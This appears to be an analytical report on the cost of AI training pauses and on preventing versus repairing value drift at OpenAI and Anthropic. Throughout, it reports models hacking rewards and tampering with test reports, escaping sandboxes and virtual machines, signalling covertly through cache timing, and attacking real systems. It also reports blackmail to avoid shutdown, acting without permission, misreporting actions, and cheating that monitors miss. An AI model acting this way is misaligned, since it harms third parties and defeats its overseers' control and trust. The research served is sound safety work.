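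On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to harden its research environments, test them against attacks, and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

Bad behaviour was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and Fortune reports that OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that threshold until it had worked out further protections. A developer with such a policy could face a delay even if its model had behaved perfectly.

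OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. Meanwhile, the company did smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the end of the hold to 28 August. The August announcement doesn't give a start date for the hold, so its full length is unclear.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of smaller research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity also remained paused until they could meet the tougher security requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, since a security pause can delay safety research too. It said that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

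The next stop came on 20 September, when a model in training got limited access to the internet through misconfigured DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October without live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company built an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages so models could still practise browsing. OpenAI says training and most evaluation don't need the live internet.

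OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company also set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. Engadget reports that the models escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to isolate them. They also found a way to communicate by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed flaws in several virtual machines and added monitoring for attempts to collaborate. Each such discovery creates more engineering work but may not require another halt.

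### Safety cases and stage reviews

Since the summer, OpenAI has added requirements that apply even when nothing has gone wrong. One is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a training run or release is acceptably safe. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI now requires every research workload in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case.

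These documents may be less rigorous than the name suggests. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. If its standards rise as the method matures, the documents will probably take longer to prepare.

The delay a safety case causes depends on when its evidence becomes available. The Indian Express lists several practices OpenAI recommends. One is having staff and AI agents review the training data before a run starts, which can happen while other preparations continue. OpenAI also suggests tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested and blocking further progress when set thresholds are crossed, which could stop a run halfway through. A third practice is testing sandboxes by having checkpoints from frontier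 runs try to break out of them. These tests can't begin until the checkpoints exist, and each needs a safety analysis first.

OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research in sandboxed environments to use by its own employees, and another before release to outside users. Each review considers the model and the safeguards around it. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

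OpenAI says that the new requirements slow the pace of its releases, but doesn't say by how much. If the two reviews between the three stages took a week each, and no other work on the model could overlap with them, the model would come out two weeks later. The company could keep training its next model in the meantime, so its research might hardly slow down.

A long wait for customers does not always mean a long delay in development. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Customers had to wait for a more capable model, but Anthropic could presumably keep working on Mythos's successors throughout.

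### Protecting values or containing the model

Of the 2026 delays, only the Mythos Preview rollback and the environment freeze were clearly meant to protect values, and the freeze also included general software repairs.

The other pauses had more to do with containment and security. OpenAI used its two-week pause to harden environments and extend monitoring, and its September pause followed a failure of network isolation. Anthropic told Axios that it needed its summer pause to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*), although the pause could look like value protection because it affected RL environments. The hold on OpenAI's largest run and Anthropic's pretraining delay had mixed purposes, because both companies wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment, or better evidence of it.

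Ordinary work on graders and environments to protect a model's values could add up to more delay than the rollback did. Companies announce pauses, but they seldom announce that a team spent three weeks revising a reward, and no developer has published a total for this work.

The two kinds of delay are also connected, since OpenAI relies on containment partly because it can't yet be confident that a model is aligned. Anthropic suspects that its failure to remove every faulty environment contributed to the July incidents, which led to weeks of containment work. Better protection of values might have saved some of that time, but not all of it, because a well-behaved model still needs protection from theft and the developer still needs evidence that the model is well behaved.

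### How much progress does a delay cost?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It estimates that the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. If a developer that normally improves at this rate stops completely for D days, it loses about

15 × D / 365

points, or 1.2 for a 30-day stop. If a share f of its usual progress continues during the stop, the loss is only (1 − f) times as large. A two-week pause in RL would cost up to 0.6 points, for example, but only 0.3 if work on pretraining, data and algorithms kept half of the usual progress going.

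The table applies the formula to the delays with a known length, on the pessimistic assumption that all progress stopped.

| Delay | Main purpose | Length | Most it would cost at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rollback | Values | 3 days of training | 0.1 points |
| Anthropic's environment freeze | Mostly values | About 30 days | 1.2 points |
| OpenAI's RL pause, announced in August | Containment and monitoring | 14 days | 0.6 points |
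| OpenAI's September pause | Containment | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Security and alignment | 42 days, if not extended | 1.7 points |

OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, so they set back development by at most about 7% of a year's progress. The true figure is probably lower because the August pause covered only RL on models intended for deployment. The loss from Anthropic's environment freeze may have been far less than 1.2 points, because training could have continued and later runs benefited from the repairs.

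These upper limits depend on steady progress and a quick restart. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, a month's stop would mean losing 2.5 points. A pause would also delay development by more than its official length if staff needed another week to get a large run working properly again. Epoch's rate describes the best score across all developers, so a single company may improve faster or slower.

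A delay that looks small on this scale can still matter a lot in competition. Mathur reports Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead if all work stopped and the competitor carried on as before. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so the same delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of it.

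If all the leading developers stopped for the same length of time, their relative positions would stay roughly the same. OpenAI has made a similar argument. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals.

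### Which delays will recur?

Some of the 2026 work should not need repeating in full. Anthropic has rebuilt its environment software and agreed a common specification, and OpenAI has built an offline web for its models. Both companies have removed older shared services that could have been vulnerable. Later models can use the improved systems, so the average delay per model shrinks with each one. If an overhaul takes a month and serves four models, the average delay is about a week per model.

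Other work recurs with every model. New environments need review, new runs need safety cases, and each model has to pass the stage reviews. There will also be more alerts and probably more rollbacks. If this added two weeks per model that couldn't overlap with other work, the recurring delay would exceed the one-off month by the third model. Developers could shorten the recurring delay by starting reviews earlier and reusing parts of earlier safety cases, much as OpenAI shortened its alignment pipeline after GPT-3 by reusing data and code.

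The distinction is less clear for containment, because a stronger model may find weaknesses that an earlier one missed. OpenAI spent much of August hardening its research environments, but in September a model still found a way to reach the internet. By early summer, most of the teams that Anthropic reassigned in April had met their criteria for returning, but by the end of November the company was moving more than 100 people to safety work. Both companies will probably have to repeat some of this work for each generation of models.

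Anthropic is also trying out a recurring delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei has proposed that the law should require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

How much such a wait slows research depends on how much the new model would have helped, because researchers can still use the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make capability research 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by about 1.4 days of progress at the old speed, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back by six to nine. If the new model would double the speed of research, the 14-day wait sets it back by 14 days, and the longer one by two to three months.

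## Is preventing value drift cheaper than repairing it?

Preventing value drift is probably cheaper than repairing it when the fault it causes would be hard to detect or would affect many kinds of behaviour, but repair is probably cheaper for a specific fault that tests measure well. No developer has published a full comparison of the two on the same frontier model, so the evidence comes from experiments that each address only part of the comparison.

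### A break-even rule

A preventive measure pays for itself when

C < Δp · L

where C is the cost of the measure, Δp is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a late failure, and L is the cost of that failure. A late failure means that someone discovers the bad behaviour only after capability RL has ended, either in release tests or in use.

Suppose prevention takes two weeks and a late failure adds eight. To break even, prevention has to cut the probability of failure by 2/8, or 25 percentage points. A measure that cut it from 40% to 15% would meet that threshold. One that cut it from 10% to zero would save only 0.8 weeks on average, less than the two weeks it takes.

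The table shows the break-even point for some hypothetical measures. Anthropic's environment freeze lasted about a month. The cost per model falls if later models use the same repaired environments.

| Preventive measure | Time per model | Reduction needed if a failure costs 8 weeks | Reduction needed if it costs 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed training prompt | 1 day | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
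| A month of repairs that serves four models | 7.5 days | 13 points | 6.7 points |
| Two weeks of extra work on one model | 14 days | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| A month of repairs that serves one model | 30 days | 54 points | 27 points |

### Costs to the developer and to others

The developer doesn't bear the whole cost of a failure, so it helps to split L into two parts:

L = L_developer + L_others

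If the eight weeks in the example are the developer's own loss, and other people suffer harm equivalent to another eight, the total loss is 16 weeks. Prevention is then worthwhile for everyone taken together if it cuts the probability by at least 12.5 points, but a developer that counts only its own losses will still require a cut of 25 points. It would reject a measure that achieved a 20-point cut, even though that measure would be worthwhile overall.

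Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security evaluations. The incidents give some idea of what others can lose. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security vendor's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

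The incidents created work for Anthropic too, which searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. But Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the evaluations had been isolated from the internet as intended. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how large L_others can be than of how much Anthropic would have saved by protecting its models' values.

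Courts and regulators can move some of the cost back to the developer. Florida's attorney general, for example, has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its guardrails. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that some expected damage from training may be acceptable if the developer can pay for it and does, but he thinks the case may be very different if the damage has no upper limit. The break-even rule has the same weakness because it needs a finite estimate of L.

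### How far does reward hacking spread?

A model that cheats only on coding tests is a minor problem that its developer may be able to fix cheaply. The cost is much higher if cheating changes how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic researchers tested whether cheating has this wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025).

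The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents. They then ran RL in production coding environments where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program with a success code before the tests could run, and another was to alter the test report to record a pass.

The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding tests, including by deceiving people and sabotaging research. Training on the documents alone had not caused this, so the RL seems to have been responsible. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

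Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, since outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's environments or Claude's weights. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) covers four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, even though it also included an instruction not to use them.

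The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One Olmo model with seven billion parameters misbehaved in 65% of cases in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but in fewer than 6% in each of three other tests. A matched model trained with the tricks disabled also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so cheating may not explain the whole result. The largest model's wider misbehaviour increased little when it learned about the tricks from the prompt.

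Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have memorised the tricks because there were only three. A model trained on many different ways to cheat might more easily learn a general habit of pursuing reward. If so, the variety of faulty environments in a training run could matter as much as their number.

Anthropic's later experiment had far more variety. Its researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments that they knew were hackable, either because a model had cheated in them during a real training run or because a quality review had found the weakness. They called the model Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible proxy for what production training might produce without the company's efforts to prevent reward hacking.

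In simulations, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked third-party systems even after describing them as real. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. Anthropic's released models, trained with the company's usual checks on environments, did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

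The experiment therefore suggests that Δp can be very large when the alternative is a run full of hackable environments, but no developer would knowingly choose such a run. Developers are more likely to be deciding whether to spend another week finding the last few faulty environments out of thousands, and the experiment does not show how the risk changes as the number of faulty environments falls from 80 to eight. Shen's small-model result suggests that a low number is not always safe, because a lower share of rule-breaking tasks delayed the habit but did not prevent it.

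The researchers found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Its goals are therefore narrower than those of a generally malicious model, but because it behaves well when there is no clear grader, the fault is easier for a developer to miss.

### What a late repair can leave behind

Misalignment in agentic tasks has also persisted in Claude models. After Claude 4, Anthropic tried to reduce how often its models took harmful actions in "honeypots", test scenarios designed to elicit unethical behaviour, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model had not misbehaved. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

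Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning worked much better, lowering the rate to about 3%. A dataset in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better still. Three million tokens of it improved the honeypot score as much as about 85 million tokens of the imitation honeypots, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit.

That broader improvement matters more than the honeypot score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitation honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A developer that trains a model on scenarios close to its tests can therefore stop the tests from detecting a problem without fixing much of it. The repair then looks cheaper than it is, because most of the expense comes later, when the model fails.

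Hacker-Opus raises a harder version of this problem. If a model mainly seeks high scores from whatever grades it, a final stage of alignment training might teach it only that the alignment grader rewards good conduct. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that such training may change a model's beliefs about graders and oversight without changing its underlying values. The improvement might then disappear when there is no obvious grader. This is a hypothesis, and Hacker-Opus actually behaved better when no grader was present. But the possibility is a reason not to treat good scores after a repair as proof that the repair worked.

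Not every failure comes from drift during capability RL. Anthropic concluded that Claude 4's behaviour in the honeypots was largely due to the lack of tool use in its safety training, so cleaning up the capability environments would have done little to prevent it. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to the existing safety environments did help, and required no new user requests. An estimate of Δp for a measure should therefore count only the failures that measure could prevent.

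### Changing the training prompt

If reward hacking is hard to eliminate, a developer might still be able to limit what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds text to the training prompt that permits or requests the hack, then leaves that text out when people use the model. A model that hacks when asked to is following instructions, so training may do less to teach it to ignore what people want.

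In one example summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked it to cheat. The model did not learn to cheat under normal prompts. In the 2025 production study, the model did learn to cheat, but the wider misalignment did not develop when the prompt presented cheating as acceptable.

This measure takes about as little compute and work as prevention can. A 40-token sentence in a 20,000-token attempt adds 0.2% to the length. If a developer can write and test it in a day, reducing the probability of an eight-week failure by two percentage points is more than enough to make up for that day. However, it does not remove the cheating, so users could still end up with a model that writes code just to pass the tests.

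Finding the right prompt may be harder than adding it. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on one small model, and the versions that encouraged cheating led to the most misalignment in two of the tests. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple prompts that had worked on toy examples failed on more realistic reward hacks in supervised fine-tuning. Only prompts close to the one used to generate the cheating examples were specific enough to work.

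In a production run, the developer often doesn't know in advance which cheats the model will discover, so it can't describe them precisely. If finding a prompt that works takes two weeks of trial runs instead of one day, the break-even point returns to 25 points. The researchers behind Hacker-Opus recommend checking environments and training transcripts, and also using inoculation prompting to limit the damage from cheats the checks miss.

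A KL penalty is another simple measure, but it might make cheating harder to detect. When Golechha and colleagues trained with a penalty of 0.02, their models still learned to cheat, but more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly. The comparison covers only a few runs, and the researchers do not claim to have established the cause. If the effect is real, a developer that adds the penalty to prevent drift could end up with a fault that its monitors are less likely to catch.

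### Confining what the model learns from cheating

A developer could instead use its monitors to penalise cheating, but a monitor that misses some kinds of cheating may just teach the model to use those. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy task. A model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?", and a flaw in the reward gives it extra credit for including words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

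An alternative called GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and controls which weights are updated after each attempt. It adds two sets of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the discardable neurons. Otherwise, it updates both sets. After training, the developer removes the discardable neurons, which also removes the cheating if the method has worked.

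The largest RL experiment used a Qwen model with eight billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles that it answered in code. The monitor could detect only one trick, replacing the test with one that always passes. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and instead deleted a rule from it in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training, but hardly cheated after the researchers removed the neurons. In a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model.

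GRAFT could suit developers with incomplete monitoring, and probably every developer's monitoring is incomplete. OpenAI, for example, leaves the rewards of flagged attempts unchanged. GRAFT might let it use the flags in training without giving the model an incentive to hide the flagged behavior.

In the researchers' experiments, however, GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than baselines such as a reward penalty, possibly because the discarded neurons had learned useful skills as well as cheating. The method can also fail if the tricks the monitor misses are too different from those it catches. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where penalties backfire, used simple rule-based monitors, and ran RL only on single-turn tasks. There is little evidence yet about GRAFT's cost or reliability in a frontier run.

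### Does early alignment survive capability training?

Another inexpensive way to prevent value drift is to give a model good values before capability RL begins. OpenAI's midtraining experiment, described earlier, used about 340 million tokens of documents about fictional AI systems. For comparison, that is about 0.006% of the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3. Such a small addition to training would be worth its cost even if it prevented very few failures, provided that its effect lasted.

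In that experiment, most of the effect did not last. The results also cast doubt on whether the documents had taught the intended values in the first place. In the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and the copy trained on documents about misbehaving ones both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on misbehaving systems did better than the one trained on well-behaved systems. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved.

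Anthropic got a more encouraging result when it trained models on text about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Training on a large, well-constructed set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with a small Claude model, the benefit of the documents about the constitution persisted through later RL.

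But that RL used environments that target harmlessness, so it was a form of alignment training, while OpenAI's RL had no safety component. The two results are therefore compatible, since early alignment may fade unless later training supports it. Anthropic explicitly does not claim that its method would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

Early training might also improve later alignment work. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. If this also happens in larger runs, a small amount of early training could make a later stage more effective, and a developer would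 not have to choose between early and later training.

The evidence for alignment training during RL itself is more direct. The evidence mentioned earlier that alignment environments reduce reward hacking and reward seeking came from the Hacker-Opus study. In its investigation of the real incidents, Anthropic also found that adding more of these environments to RL reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Biased reasoning here means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing with the task, as Mythos 5 did when it kept insisting that the real internet was a simulation. Neither finding includes a cost figure, so a break-even point can't be calculated.

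### How cheap can repair be?

The best evidence for repair comes from an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix alignment failures in a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and compliance with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and checked the model's scores on several safety benchmarks.

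The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half of the gap. The best method for each of the ten faults closed 59% of the gap on average, with a range from 26% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to 96% for reward hacking. Each of these methods also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

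The agents were cheap to run, at about $4 of computation an hour each. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 per fault, plus the GPU time for training. The researchers excluded 39 of 1,601 methods because agents had cheated, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

The models had only two to seven billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. This checkpoint had some initial training on alignment data but had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. An agent based on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

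If a late failure took only 60 hours to repair, two weeks of prevention could never save time, even if it were certain to work. But the result probably understates the work a real repair would take. The agent had optimised its data for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, which favours it in the comparison with the released model. The experiment also tested whether a small dataset could add alignment to an early checkpoint, not whether it could undo a habit that a long RL run had repeatedly rewarded. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive RL on other tasks.

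Fixing one alignment fault can make another worse, so the researchers had the agent work on all ten faults together and reject any change that made one significantly worse. Late safety training has also reduced reasoning ability in some experiments, and this study's tests would not detect every such loss.

The greatest limitation is that the agents need a test that reveals the fault. Without a benchmark for a rare or unfamiliar failure, they have no score to improve. Hacker-Opus's misbehaviour, for example, was very hard to detect with normal alignment tests. Some failures might also appear only during work that takes an agent days, which would make every attempt at repair slow and expensive.

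It is possible to include this in the break-even rule. Let u be the probability that tests miss a fault, R the cost of repairing a fault they catch, and H the cost of one they miss. Then

L = (1 − u) · R + u · H

Suppose a repair takes 60 hours, or about 0.36 weeks, and a missed fault does harm equivalent to 40 weeks of work. If tests miss one fault in five, the expected loss per fault, L, is about 8.3 weeks, almost all of it from missed faults. To break even, two weeks of prevention must then reduce the probability of a fault by about 24 percentage points. If better tests miss only one fault in 20, L falls to about 2.3 weeks and the required reduction rises to about 85 percentage points.

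These inputs are invented, but they show why cheap repair alone doesn't determine whether prevention is worth its cost. As repair gets cheaper, the case for prevention depends more on faults that tests miss. A developer could therefore spend the same money on better tests instead, and one that can't improve its tests has more reason to prevent faults.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a late failure of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

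OpenAI found the problem in testing before release, so the faulty model did not reach the public. The company said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had recently paused after an agent got around its internet restrictions. On CNBC, Sam Altman described the cancellation as a normal decision not to ship a model that would not have been good for users.

OpenAI did not have to discard everything, and it hopes to use the same base model for further RL runs and future versions of GPT-6. Restarting from the base model would keep the pretraining and repeat only the later stages. With a schedule like Olmo 3 Think's, where post-training took nine of 56 days, a restart would take nine days, which is less than two weeks of prevention. If post-training took half of the 56 days, a restart would take 28 days, and two weeks of prevention would, on average, save as much time as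 it took if it cut the probability of failure by 50 percentage points. The growth of capability RL therefore strengthens the case for prevention, because developers may have to repeat more work.

OpenAI has not said how long GPT-6.1 Astra's RL took or what caused the two regressions. It announced in August that it was applying alignment techniques across more stages of RL, but it is unclear whether this model's training included all of those changes. The new runs will cost less than a new model, but they could reproduce the same faults if OpenAI reuses the environments or graders that caused them.

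## Which teams are responsible for safety during training?

Several teams share responsibility for safety during training at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company has published a full account of who can change a reward or stop a run, though Anthropic's description of how it repairs its RL environments comes closest. That description shows that a company can detect a faulty environment and still keep training on it. One likely reason is that the people who build an environment benefit from keeping it, while others deal with its defects.

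### Three ways to divide the work

A developer can give safety work to a separate alignment team, which receives the model after capability training. It can instead place safety staff inside the teams that run capability RL. Or it can make the capability teams meet safety targets themselves and have independent reviewers check the results. Real companies mix these arrangements, but the table shows who would probably hold the main powers in the simplest version of each.

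| | Separate alignment team | Safety staff inside capability teams | Capability teams with safety targets and independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls compute? | The alignment team, but only for its own stage | The capability lead | The capability lead, who has to cover the cost of meeting the targets |
| Who can change a capability reward? | The capability team | Safety staff, if the lead agrees | The capability team, subject to review |
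| Who can stop a run? | The capability team | The lead, perhaps at the request of safety staff | The capability team or the reviewers |
| Who answers for a regression? | In practice, the alignment team | Often unclear | The capability team |

If a coding run made a model less honest about which tests it had run, a separate alignment team would first see the problem after training had ended. That team could train the model to be more honest, but it couldn't repair the environments that had caused the change, so the next run might cause the same problem. The coding team would have little reason to repair the environments, because its scores were good and another team was doing the extra work.

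A safety researcher inside the coding team might notice the problem in the first week and suggest a change to the grader the same day. But the coding lead still controls the schedule, and probably the researcher's performance review, so the researcher could find it hard to keep raising objections, even if the first one is easy.

If the coding team had to meet an honesty target, it would have a reason to fix its environments before the run. But a team can raise its score on a known honesty test without making the model much more honest. Similarly, training on imitation honeypots improved Claude's honeypot scores more than its wider behaviour. So the reviewers need tests that the team hasn't seen and the power to delay the run if the model fails.

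### Anthropic's environment owners and reviewers

Anthropic's arrangement resembles capability teams with independent review, although its alignment training staff also work with the RL teams to improve environments. During the April freeze, Anthropic left repairs to the environment owners, which makes sense because they are the most likely to know whether an attempt failed because of the model or a faulty test. Each environment also needed a new certification before it could return to training. Anthropic doesn't name the certifier, though its environment quality team is the obvious candidate.

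The weak point came earlier, when a person had to decide whether an automatic flag was right. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer than they should have been. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the monitoring more precise.

This account leaves out who holds some of the most important powers. Anthropic discarded three days of the Mythos Preview run in February and froze the production environments in April, but it describes both as company decisions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an alignment researcher could have ordered either of them or would have needed the agreement of the people running RL.

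### Why a reviewer might dismiss a correct flag

Anthropic doesn't say who the reviewers were or why they made these mistakes. Some mistakes are likely whenever automatic checks raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the checks flag 90 of those along with 90 sound ones. Half the flags are false, so reviewers soon learn to doubt them. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct flags, 18 faulty environments stay in training, in addition to the 10 the checks missed.

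Incentives can make this worse. Let W be the cost of removing a sound environment, D the harm from keeping a faulty one, and q the probability that a flag is correct. Removing the environment is better for everyone taken together when

q · D > (1 − q) · W

which is the same as q > W / (W + D). If D is four times W, the developer should remove an environment whenever the flag has more than a 20% chance of being right.

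But the person who decides may not feel both losses equally. Removing an environment immediately hurts its owner, who may have spent weeks on it and may get credit for the skills it teaches. A defect does its harm later and mostly to other people, including the alignment staff who have to correct the model and the users who rely on it. If the decision-maker feels all of W but only a quarter of D, the two losses look equal, and they will remove the environment only if the flag is more likely right than wrong. They would then wrongly keep the environment whenever the flag has between a 20% and 50% chance of being correct, even if they judged the odds perfectly.

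This problem is most serious if owners review their own environments. An independent reviewer has less to lose, but may still need the owner to explain a complicated task, and the people the defect would harm are not there to present their side. Working more closely with owners could therefore improve the monitors but also give owners more influence over the verdict.

A developer could change the incentive by counting defects found later against the team that built the environment, or by giving teams credit for withdrawing a bad environment. But counting defects against teams might discourage them from reporting the ones they find themselves. Stricter criteria for dismissing a flag would not change the incentives, but reviewers would need more evidence to dismiss one.

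### Outside vendors and small alignment teams

Environment owners may have even less reason to find faults if they work for another company. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) claim in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that data vendors supply Chinese developers with unreliable RL environments. They say that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 models had leaks in their Git logs, which record earlier versions of the code and may contain the answer to a task. A vendor paid on delivery has little reason to search for such leaks unless the buyer checks.

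CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They also report, from conversations with employees, that project leads prefer to assign senior researchers to capabilities work. The estimate warrants caution because their post doesn't explain how they counted, and they are seeking partners, investment and donations for a programme that would put their own staff inside these companies to find and fix broken environments.

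Even an accurate count of alignment staff could understate how much safety work a company does. The environment owners at Anthropic who spent part of April repairing tasks were doing safety work, but the count would probably leave them out. A company with a small alignment team could in principle do a lot of safety work if its capability teams had the right duties. Still, a team of five to ten people could hardly review environments at the rate a frontier developer produces them, let alone build alignment training as well.

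### OpenAI's separate teams and the 20% pledge

OpenAI initially had several safety teams. In October 2023, it described a Safety Systems team for deploying its best models safely, a Superalignment team for aligning future superintelligent systems, and a new Preparedness team for catastrophic risks. A joint board with Microsoft had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability, but it did not review earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a given size.

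When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the team's work, spread over four years. Because that amount was fixed, OpenAI could keep its promise while giving alignment a smaller share of its compute as the company grew. If its total compute grew fivefold, for example, the pledged amount would be only 4% of the new total.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Carrier Management (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 and moved some of its members to other groups. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that month. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the 20% of compute OpenAI had pledged. A separate safety team can therefore depend on executives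 who have other uses for the same compute, even when it has a clear mission, prominent leaders and a public pledge.

### Safety under a vice president of research

OpenAI has since moved its safety teams closer to research. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes a July 2026 memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. News of the change came out just before the attack on Hugging Face, so the change can't have been a response to the attack.

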